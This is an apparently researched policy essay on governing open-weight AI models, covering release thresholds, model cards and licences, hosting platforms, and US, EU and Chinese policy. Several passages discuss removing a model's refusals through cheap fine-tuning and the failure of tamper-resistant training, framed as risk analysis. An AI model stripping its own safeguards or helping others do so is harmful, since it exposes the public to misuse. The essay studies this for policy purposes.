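Suppose a company has a new model with 100 billion weights. After the company removes the model's refusals and trains it in hacking, it builds working attacks for 40% of the flaws in a test. The best open model already available reaches 30% after similar training, and the best closed model reaches 75%.

At two bytes each, the weights take up 200 GB, so they fit easily on a server with eight 80 GB processors. A skilled developer could rent such a server and fine-tune the model with a method that needs little compute, such as LoRA. Within weeks, ordinary users could probably download a version that never refuses. The deployment environment and the threat sources are therefore unfavourable. Resilience is mixed, because browsers update themselves but many factories run old software.

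Suppose the company would restrict a closed model that scored 50% on this test. Under the framework, its threshold for an open model should be lower. The company can publish the weights if it sets that threshold at 45%, but not if it sets it at 35%. The framework gives no method for choosing between these figures, and a company that wants to publish will be tempted to choose the higher one.

The framework also leaves unclear whose resilience counts. It refers to "the receiving society", but anyone in the world can download open weights, and an attacker in one country can use them against a clinic in another. A developer that considered only the best-defended country would neglect everyone else, but using the worst-defended country as the standard might rule out releasing almost any capable model.

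If the company puts the model in the yellow zone, it might give security partners access for two months. If the partners fix the browsers but the factories remain exposed, the company has to decide again whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the framework sets no limit on how many factories can be left unprotected. Tse and colleagues accept that people with different tolerances for risk will reach different conclusions about the same model. The framework has the company answer the right questions, but it is voluntary, and nobody outside the company has to agree with the answers.

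### What developers' documents report

Casper and colleagues' survey of what developers disclose suggests that such detailed reasoning is rare. They selected the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads as of 15 October 2025, counting only those that had released general-purpose models that year. They then searched the technical report or model card for each organisation's most downloaded model family for five kinds of safeguard.

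| Safeguard | Families that mention it | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related data curation | 6 of 10 | A section for IBM's Granite-3.3; a paragraph each for gpt-oss, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano and Microsoft's Phi-4; one to three sentences each for Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 |
| Tests after tampering | 1 of 10 | A separate paper on gpt-oss |
| Tamper-resistant training | 0 of 10 | |
| Staged deployment | 0 of 10 | |
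| Methods for tracing models | 0 of 10 | |

The documents for DeepSeek-R1, LG's EXAONE-Deep, LLaDA-8B and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 mention none of the five. Casper and colleagues also checked six image and video models that other researchers had linked to deepfakes. The documents for only two of the six mention data curation, in three sentences or fewer.

Casper and colleagues say their table isn't a scorecard and that "no mention" could mean a developer doesn't use the safeguards, uses them without saying so, or has no effective method available. The third explanation is likely for tamper-resistant training, given how badly the existing methods did in independent tests.

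A developer's silence about a safeguard is also stronger evidence of its absence in some cases than in others. Outsiders can see whether a company offered public hosted access before publishing the weights, even if its documents don't say so, but they can't see which training documents it discarded. A developer may have a good reason not to disclose a watermark, since describing it could help people remove it.

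A mention of a safeguard is also weak evidence, because the audit records how much developers write about it, not whether it works. Filtering seems to give the most lasting protection when it is applied to the data for the main training, but some of the six families' descriptions of data curation concern only later training. The clearest finding is that outsiders can't tell from these documents what protection most of the models have.

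### Model cards, use policies and licences

People usually learn what they are downloading and what they may do with it from three kinds of document. A model card describes the model and its limitations. An acceptable use policy lists uses the developer forbids, such as writing malware. A licence gives legal permission to use, change and share the model, sometimes with conditions.

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They found that 99.6% had a model card and 85% stated a licence, but only 21.2% referred to a use policy. About three-quarters of the cards had some safety content, but this was often just a general warning that the model may produce harmful content, with no details of how it was tested or when its safeguards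 fail.

Chae and colleagues counted safety-related keywords in model cards and found almost no relationship between a model's popularity and how much its card said about safety, so demand alone doesn't seem to make developers write more. The company mattered far more, and Meta and Google generally wrote more than Alibaba. Counting keywords can't distinguish a careful test from a passing reference. The researchers propose a standard safety card that would state which models a new one descends from or learned from, how its developer trained it to behave, and how it performed in specified safety tests.

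Use policies often conflict with licences. Of the 500 models, 61.4% have permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which allow any use. For example, Alibaba publishes a usage policy for Qwen but doesn't mention it in the model cards or licences, and most Qwen models in the sample use Apache 2.0. A user could reasonably argue that the licence permits what the policy forbids. A developer that wants binding restrictions has to put them in the licence, as Meta does with Llama, but then the model no longer counts as open source.

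It is uncertain whether developers can enforce the licences and use policies they attach to model weights. Open-source licences rest on copyright, which normally requires a human author, and it isn't clear that courts would apply it to weights produced by training. A use policy can also bind people as a contract, but usually only if they agreed to it or at least had proper notice. According to Chae and colleagues, American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that users can read only by following a link. The developer would also have to find out about the misuse.

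Restrictions become weaker still as people modify the model. Suppose a developer forbids using its model for surveillance. Someone fine-tunes the model and uploads the result with a new card that doesn't mention the rule, then someone else compresses that version and uploads it again. Whoever downloads the last copy may never learn of the rule. A May 2026 study by Xu and colleagues, which Tse and colleagues cite, found that derivatives uploaded to sharing platforms don't reliably preserve the original's use restrictions.

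Some derivative models are subject to more than one licence, even when their makers handle licensing correctly. DeepSeek's distilled models, for instance, come with an MIT licence but are also subject to the licences of the models DeepSeek started from.

Licences work best against large companies, which are easy to identify and have a lot to lose in court. noze reports that GLM-5.3's licence, for example, is almost the same as the MIT licence but adds one condition. A company that sells access to models and has group revenue above $10 billion in any twelve months must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. Setting conditions for large hosts makes sense because they can monitor their customers. But Z.ai decides what the review covers and could use it to obstruct a competitor. The condition doesn't apply to the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which has an ordinary MIT licence. By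 2 September people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the full model 94,403 times.

### What hosting platforms can enforce

Once a developer has published the weights, the companies that distribute and run them have most of the remaining control. Tse and colleagues note that developers themselves acknowledge, in documents such as Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, that methods for monitoring open models after release are still poor. As indirect substitutes, Tse and colleagues suggest studying abuse of similar hosted models, checking publicly shared derivatives, and exchanging warnings about incidents.

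Sites that distribute model files, such as Hugging Face and ModelScope, can remove a model, require people to apply for access, and set rules for what a model card must contain. Unlike companies that run models for customers, they can't see how people use a model. Identity checks would therefore be more useful at those companies, although a distributor could also require them for the most dangerous downloads.

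Distributors struggle to enforce even their existing rules. Casper and colleagues say that platforms such as Hugging Face can't reliably identify and remove models that violate their content policies, because they host so many models and new ones arrive constantly. Platforms may find some of these models by searching names and descriptions for words such as "uncensored", but uploaders can avoid those words. Testing every upload for dangerous abilities would be expensive, particularly if the platform had to fine-tune each model first.

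Tracking models' ancestry and licence terms would take less work. The Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3 already lists 3 fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones. A platform could require anyone who uploads a derivative to name the parent model, then automatically copy the parent's licence and use policy to the new page. Comparing the weights of two models takes little computation, so the platform could check a sample of these declarations. This wouldn't stop criminals, but a company that downloaded a derivative would at least know which rules the original developer had set.

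## The policy dispute in the United States

American developers have so far decided for themselves whether to publish a model's weights. The federal government chose to monitor open models in 2024 and to encourage them in 2025. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, officials considered restricting Chinese open models. Much of the debate since then has been about which restrictions could work on files that anyone can copy.

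### From watching to encouraging

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, reported that there was too little evidence to show either that restrictions on open-weight models were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended no restrictions at that point, but advised the government to collect evidence about the models' risks, check it against agreed indicators, and act if the risks grew. *To beat China, embrace open-source AI*, an opinion article in Mint by members of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, says the NTIA concluded that the marginal risks of open models didn't justify restrictions, but omits its finding that the evidence was also too thin to rule out future restrictions.

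On 13 January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published a rule that required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The rule did not cover models whose weights are public, which the LessWrong essay *The Open Weight Paradox* describes as its central weakness. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since controlling them would achieve little. Each stronger open release would therefore have narrowed the controls on closed models.

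The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, recorded in June 2026, the former White House official Chris McGuire said the administration was not enforcing the Biden-era controls on models.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 left the choice between open and closed release to developers and told federal agencies to support open models, for example by helping startups and universities get computing power. It also asked CAISI to evaluate Chinese models.

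The Andreessen Horowitz article attributes China's lead in open models to the earlier period, when policymakers spent "two crucial years" treating open-source AI as a threat. This explanation fits the timeline poorly, because no federal limit on publishing weights took effect in those years, and Meta released its largest Llama 3.1 model in July 2024, while California's legislature was still considering the bill the article criticizes most. Fear of future rules may have discouraged other companies from publishing weights, but the article gives no evidence of how many.

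### California's shutdown duty

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to make sure it could promptly shut the model down.

Shutting down a hosted model means turning off the developer's own servers. Once the weights are public, the developer can't reach the copies on other people's machines. If a shutdown duty covers every copy, nobody can publish weights and comply, so the duty is in effect a ban on publishing them. If it covers only the copies a developer controls, developers can comply easily, but it doesn't apply to the copies a criminal would use. The final text of SB 1047 limited the duty to copies the developer controls.

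The Andreessen Horowitz article says the bill would have made open-source developers monitor and control what others did with their models. That overstates the shutdown duty but is closer to a separate duty concerning derivative models. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that these models didn't cause catastrophic harm, unless somebody else had spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning. Developers of open models would have found this duty much harder to meet, since a few dollars' worth of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals.

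Governor Gavin Newsom objected that California's SB 1047 regulated models based on their size and cost, without considering how people used them. The state's later law, SB 53 of 2025, does not require developers to be able to shut down their models. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

The idea came back in Congress in July 2026, when Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), would require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Companies that defied an emergency order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill would cover a system only if training it cost more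 than $100 million and the company offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

The revenue test would exclude most open-weight models. Many hosts share the income from an open model, so few are likely to earn enough from one to meet the test, and a person running a private copy earns nothing. Lieu's bill would therefore apply mainly to hosted systems, which avoids the problem that SB 1047 ran into.

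### July 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and officials responded within days. SiliconANGLE reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese developers of open-weight models, and that Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of training K3 by distillation from Anthropic's leading model. In 2025, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have effectively stopped American companies from using their models without a licence. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred bans on particular models to a blanket ban.

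On 24 July Microsoft and 24 other companies and organisations published the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose prohibition, ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", and want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". They also ask policymakers to give startups and researchers more computing power and to pay for shared datasets and testing tools. On distillation, they favour targeted legal action against unlawful copying but oppose limits on the technique itself. The letter does not mention China, although the reported plans concerned only Chinese models.

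OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. By 28 July the list had 77 signatories, including AMD, Cisco and SpaceX, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. By 3 September Lawfare counted more than 230 besides Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta.

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) identified Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that had declined to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained his position in a post that Anthropic published on 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3's weights. He wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

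Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. It makes no difference to this danger whether the government publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model may be one it trains in secret. His second fear is misuse and faulty alignment, which open weights could make worse. He argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would address neither fear, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing a model.

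He asks for three other measures:

- *Chips.* The United States should stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, and act against smuggling. Amodei thinks China can't build stronger models than America's without American chips.
- *Distillation.* The government should deter large-scale copying from closed models, because it lets Chinese developers get more out of the chips they have.
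- *Tests.* All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should go through mandatory safety tests before release. Weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

The first measure would tighten existing rules. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* reports that in July 2026 the United States allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers, with a 25% surcharge, and blocked sales of the newer Blackwell chips. A senior Commerce official called the quantity sold so far "trivial". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports critics' argument that a complete cut-off would mainly help China's own chip industry. Even so, Chinese models could fall behind for some years while Chinese chipmakers catch up. A shortage of chips is also one reason Chinese companies publish weights, so tighter controls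 might weaken Chinese models without reducing the number of open ones.

### Whether mandatory tests amount to a ban

Iaso (2026) argues in *Anthropic posted cringe on main* that Anthropic's proposals amount to a ban on open weights, whatever Amodei calls them. Whether that is fair depends on what a test would require of an open model.

Suppose regulators tested each model with its refusals removed and with extra training in hacking, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Models with little dangerous ability would pass, and these probably include most open models published so far. A very capable open model would fail, and its developer couldn't fix this by adding safeguards, because no existing safeguard reliably survives a determined attacker. A closed developer with an equally capable model could pass by relying on filters and account bans. The test would therefore forbid open release of very capable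 models but permit hosted release.

Iaso is therefore right about the most capable models, if the tests are realistic, but wrong about open weights as a category. Amodei says open models should be tested to see whether they add risk, and mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on keeping dangerous knowledge in separate parts of a model. If such methods worked well enough, a capable open model could pass the tests too.

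The two camps agree on more than the publicity suggested. Both oppose a blanket ban and want legal action against unlawful copying of closed models. The signatories and Amodei differ mainly over when someone must produce evidence of danger. Waiting for "demonstrated harms", as the letter proposes, is more reasonable for fraud than for biological weapons.

### Who stands to gain

Each side accuses the other of acting for money. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (22 July 2026) reported that closed developers would benefit from greater scrutiny of open models. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned of regulatory capture, meaning that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, at a valuation that Axios thought might reach a trillion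 dollars.

OpenAI's position is the least clear. It signed the letter within days of that article, yet The Decoder, again citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying privately for limits on Chinese open models. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, had called open weights "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. He argues that a company has less time to recover the cost of a new model if somebody gives away a close substitute a few months later. He also predicted that if open weights dominated, the state would end up providing AI as public infrastructure.

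*Open Models, Closed Minds*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, replies that both claims misunderstand how markets create value. The evidence on Ball's first claim is mixed. Open models earned only about 4% of the revenue on OpenRouter in mid-2025, too little to frighten many investors. But Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026) reports that by August 2026, 60% of American token requests on the service went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. A share of tokens is not the same as a share of revenue, but a shift that large could well affect what closed developers can charge.

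The letter's signatories, who include Andreessen Horowitz, have interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, Microsoft and Google sell access to such models, and The Decoder notes that many of the letter's backers want to curb the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic.

These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't refute any of them. It helps to look at where a company argues against its own interests. Amodei rejects a ban on business use, though he points out that it would protect American AI companies from competition. His other three measures conflict much less with Anthropic's interests. Two would hold back its Chinese rivals, and the third would require tests that Anthropic already runs in some form. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, finds Anthropic's cyber security concerns credible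 but expects restrictions on access to favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

### What each proposal could reach

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | What it could do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on business use of Chinese open models | American companies | Reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers | Criminals and foreign users |
| Ban on named models | American companies and hosts | Remove a particular model from legal use | Successors, and derivatives under other names |
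| Procurement rules | Public agencies and their contractors | Keep chosen models off government networks | Everyone else |
| Liability for hosts | Companies that run models for customers | Give hosts a reason to screen users or drop a model | Private machines and foreign hosts |
| Tests before release | Developers within reach of American law | Stop or delay a dangerous release | Foreign developers, unless their governments join in |
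| Export controls on weights | Developers, before publication | Keep a closed model from foreign users | Published weights and misuse at home |
| Export controls on chips | Chipmakers and cloud companies | Slow the training of future models | Models already released |

A ban on named models is narrower than a ban on all Chinese models, but it is hard to apply to models built on the banned ones. Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A regulator that banned Kimi K2.5 would have to decide whether the ban covered Anysphere's model and every other derivative, many of which aren't reliably labeled with their parent model. The list would also go out of date quickly. Moonshot, for example, had released a successor to K3 by November.

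Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) were still asking in November of that year what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it and what it would mean for digital sovereignty (*Where the Weight Lies*, Lawfare). These questions also matter to other countries, because a European company that built its product on Qwen might have to replace the model before selling to American customers.

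**Procurement.** Governments can restrict their own purchases much more easily. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek's app from government devices in early 2025. The app sends users' data to China, but a copy of DeepSeek's weights running on an agency's own computers sends nothing back, though the agency may still worry about hidden faults or insecure code. A sensible procurement rule would treat the app and the weights differently.

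**Export controls.** Export law can take a hosted model offline, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. The Commerce Department issued the order in an unpublished letter on 12 June, and it covered even foreigners living in the United States. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, a second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners, and Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions. The government published nothing about the orders in the Federal Register, where federal rules normally appear.

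The order worked because Anthropic could turn the models off. A similar letter to Z.ai about GLM-5.2 would have achieved nothing, even if Z.ai had obeyed it, because other people already had the weights. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, published in Lawfare, Khawam (2026) concludes that export controls can still work after publication, "but only at the right chokepoints". For open weights, the obvious chokepoints are the supply of chips for training the next model and the companies with enough processors to run the largest existing models.

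Export controls could also stop American companies from publishing weights, since anyone abroad could download them. Just Security opposes using the controls this way, arguing that developers would have to check who each user was, which would end open access and probably weaken American open models. It adds that the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States and that Chinese developers could keep publishing.

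*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) proposes dropping export controls that don't achieve their aims and focusing instead on firms that provide access to models. Lawfare describes a proposal that goes further by making companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

Controlling hosts works best for models as large as Kimi K3, which few people can run themselves. Criminals could still use a foreign host, though less conveniently. Making hosts liable for every harm a customer causes would probably drive smaller ones out of business. Requiring them to check identities and act on reports of abuse would cost much less and still preserve some records of use.

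An American testing law would bind Thinking Machines but not Moonshot, which is Chinese. Amodei acknowledges this and says testing has to be global, with even the Chinese Communist Party taking part. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too. Until testing is global, a testing law alone would put American open models at a disadvantage. Congress could reduce that disadvantage by barring American hosts from offering any highly capable model that hasn't passed the tests, including foreign ones. Moonshot could still publish its models, but it would have a commercial reason to submit them for testing.

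Any requirement to get approval before publishing weights may also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. In a partial precedent from 2000, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People can't read weights in the same way, so a court might well decide differently about them.

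### The position in December 2026

Congress has several relevant bills before it, and none of them would ban open weights:

| Bill | What it would do | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Promote American open models and publicise the risks of models from foreign adversaries | Passed a House subcommittee on 1 September |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Give the federal AI testing centre a basis in law | Passed a House committee by 29 votes to 0 in June |
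| FRONTIER Act | Set rules on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, and limit state laws on the same subjects | Co-sponsor outlined changes on 19 November, with no text yet |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require companies to be able to shut down large commercial systems | In a House committee |

The first bill deals with open models most directly. It directs the Commerce Department to identify what holds back American open models and to work with companies on their adoption. Rep. Gabe Evans's office announced the subcommittee vote in *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026), a legislation tracker page, shows the bill still in committee. *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, accuses the bill of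 double standards for promoting American open models while requiring regular warnings about foreign ones. The accusation has some merit if officials publicise risks that American models share, but not if they base the warnings on tests applied to both countries' models.

The second bill directs CAISI to measure the risks of frontier systems and exchange information with outside organisations, according to Rep. Foushee's office (2026). The office's summary mentions no duty for developers to submit their models for testing.

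In August, the White House issued a framework for testing advanced models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls bans on open models "a terrible idea" but argues that these models should still be subject to requirements to reduce risk, because their ordinary use, like that of closed models, carries foreseeable dangers.

Republicans on the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China published a report in November on American companies' dependence on Chinese open models. They looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which all said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Through a paid service, American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Uren finds the report vague about the security risks because it warns of problems that ordinary tests might not detect, and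 any AI system could have such problems. DoorDash already treats everything a model produces as untrusted and checks that nobody has altered the files it downloads.

Uren supports the report's call for the United States to build up its own open models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October, proposes a way to do it. Under this proposal, the leading laboratories would get the protection from antitrust law that they want so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. In exchange, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each model had passed independent risk tests.

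The Institute admits that the range of suitable models is narrow, because each must be good enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and of little use to anyone copying the company's best work. The range is even narrower if Chinese open models are only about six months behind, because a laboratory would then have to publish a model it had been selling until recently. That seems workable for general office tasks, but for hacking it would mean giving away abilities that OpenAI and Anthropic now reserve for registered users.

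Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, while Donald Trump remains president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects Democrats to press for safety rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Stricter limits on chip exports could come sooner. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties want them in the year-end defence bill. If they succeed, Congress will have acted on the first of Amodei's three measures before deciding anything about open weights themselves.

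## Rules in the European Union and China

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets binding rules for open-weight models. China regulates companies that offer AI services to the public, and in October 2026 it proposed export controls that would cover the weights of its largest models. Both want open models to do well but treat the strongest ones differently from the rest.

### What a free licence changes under the AI Act

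The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, posting weights where Europeans can download them counts as putting the model on the market. The Act therefore applies to Moonshot in Beijing as well as Mistral in Paris.

A free and open licence removes some of these duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk:

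| Duty | Free and open licence, no systemic risk | Systemic risk, any licence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Exempt | Applies |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Exempt | Applies |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Exempt | Applies |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Applies | Applies |
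| Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft | Does not apply | Applies |

The two duties that still apply to every open model concern its training data, because publishing weights reveals little about what a developer trained on. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, because publishing a dangerous model does not make it safer. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), an early version of the EU's voluntary guide to compliance, divided its chapters in the same way.

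Under the guidelines' strict definition, the licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying. The developer must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or requires large companies to negotiate separate terms. A qualifying licence may require users to credit the developer and may contain narrow, proportionate bans on dangerous uses.

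By this test, gpt-oss and DeepSeek-R1 qualify, while Llama and Kimi K3 don't, since both require some large companies to get separate permission. GLM-5.3 is harder to classify. Z.ai could call its security review for large hosts a safety measure, but the Commission might well disagree, because the review depends on a company's revenue rather than on how the company uses the model.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can change this threshold without a new law, and it can also designate a model trained with less computation as a systemic risk. The 2026 amendments to the Act mainly postponed duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and the Commission's original proposal for the amendments did not change the threshold.

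It may need that second power because a capable model can fall below the threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 on Epoch's index, but Epoch estimates that its training computation was below the threshold. The Chinese models with the most training computation used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the threshold, according to Epoch estimates cited by ChinaTalk.

### When a firm that fine-tunes becomes a provider

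Under the guidelines, a European insurer that fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on a billion tokens of its own documents would become a provider of a new model if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

Meta trained the model on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, the sums are:

- *Original training:* 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵
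- *One third of that:* 1.3 × 10²⁵
- *The insurer's fine-tuning:* 6 × 405 billion × 1 billion ≈ 2.4 × 10²¹

The insurer uses about one five-thousandth of the threshold compute. To cross the threshold, it would have to train on 5.2 trillion tokens, which would cost around $35 million if an H100 rents for $4 an hour and performs 400 trillion operations a second. Almost no company that adapts an open model will do this, and according to the guidelines, few modifications are likely to qualify at present.

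If the insurer can't find out or estimate how much computation the original model took, the guidelines set the limit at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models. A firm that exceeds the limit with a model without systemic risk has to document only its own changes. Llama 3.1 405B is above the systemic-risk threshold, so the insurer would also take on the heavier duties if it exceeded the limit.

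Two other rules could still affect the insurer. If it uses the model to price life insurance, the AI Act treats the finished product as a high-risk system, even if the fine-tuning took little computation. If a model's developer has clearly excluded the EU from its release, the guidelines treat whoever builds the model into a product for the EU market as the model's provider.

The one-third test is easy to apply, but computation is the wrong measure for safety, because removing a model's refusals takes only a tiny share of the computation used to train it. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, warn that people who modify models can compromise safety features and so make rules for the original developers ineffective. They consider imposing duties directly on modifiers as one remedy.

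Lowering the computing threshold would be a poor way to impose such duties, because the threshold would apply to insurers and hospitals long before it applied to the people who publish "uncensored" models. A rule against knowingly distributing a model stripped of its safeguards would fit the problem better, though it would also affect security researchers who use such models legitimately.

### Duties that assume the developer keeps control

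A provider of a model with systemic risk has to manage that risk for as long as the model is in use. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Code calls for assessments before release and monitoring afterwards. A developer that publishes a model's weights can carry out all of the assessments but only part of the monitoring.

The final Code, published in July 2025, deals with this by allowing different methods. To monitor a model, a developer can collect user reports, pay people who find faults, and watch software repositories and public forums for signs of misuse. The developer's safeguards should take account of how it plans to release the model and withstand attacks that include fine-tuning. The Code also lists initially withholding the weights as a way to reduce risk.

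The Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a recall can't remove private copies, so the decision whether to publish matters most. Since no safeguard in the weights reliably stops a determined attacker, a developer that took the Code literally could publish a very capable model only if the risk was acceptable with the safeguards removed.

Open releases also affect what the Code expects of closed developers. A framework published by METR (2025) limits the duty to protect unreleased weights to models at least as good as any open-weight model already on the market. That makes sense, because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. But each stronger open release then lets developers guard better closed models less carefully.

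The Code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign it, and no leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories in August 2025.

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026 and include fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, reports that on 24 August the Commission's AI Office sent leading laboratories formal requests for details of their security practices. The requests show that the Office is willing to use its powers, but they have little bearing on open-weight models, since protection against theft is the duty that matters least for a model anyone can download. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

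### China's support for openness and its limits

In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai: "We must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing." Webster (2026), a China scholar at Stanford, disagrees in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* with people who took this as a commitment to keep releasing weights. Xi's next point was that AI must be secure and controllable, and the phrase "open source and openness" comes from a 2017 plan, written before large language models existed. Webster thinks the government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

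He infers that officials didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, because they could have stopped the releases and didn't. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds, because the strongest models need expensive hardware and anyone who wants to reach a large audience in China has to pass identity checks on closely monitored platforms. He considers a cyber threat to Chinese interests a more plausible reason for officials to change course.

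It is easy to mix up what China has decided, what it has proposed and what the press has reported:

| 2026 | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| July | Commerce Ministry meetings about limiting advanced models | Press report from unnamed sources |
| 14 September | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Published advice |
| 16 October | Registration before exporting listed technologies | In force |
| 16 October | Export bans and licences for AI technologies | Draft |
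| Early November | Faster introduction of safety standards | Official announcement |

The July report came from Reuters, which cited three people familiar with the discussions. *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, from Webster's newsletter Transpacifica, quotes its main points. Reuters reported that the ministry had met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open. The limits might apply only to future models, and it wasn't clear whether or when they would take effect.

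Webster called the report suggestive but inconclusive and named two signs to watch for. One was a laboratory keeping its best model closed after previously publishing its best work. The other was open models released with limits the government required.

### What the standards committee recommends

*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) comes from TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI under the country's internet regulator. The framework calls innovation the first priority and warns of automated cyber attacks and self-improving models. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) says the previous edition wasn't binding but could preview later standards and perhaps regulations. It also notes growing concern in that edition about the abuse of open-source models.

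Tse and colleagues summarise TC260's advice on open models but don't say which edition it comes from. The committee wants developers and open-source communities to work together on rules for disclosing risks, to define prohibited uses clearly, and to settle who is responsible for security. Tse and colleagues mention no ban and no capability level above which a developer should keep its weights private.

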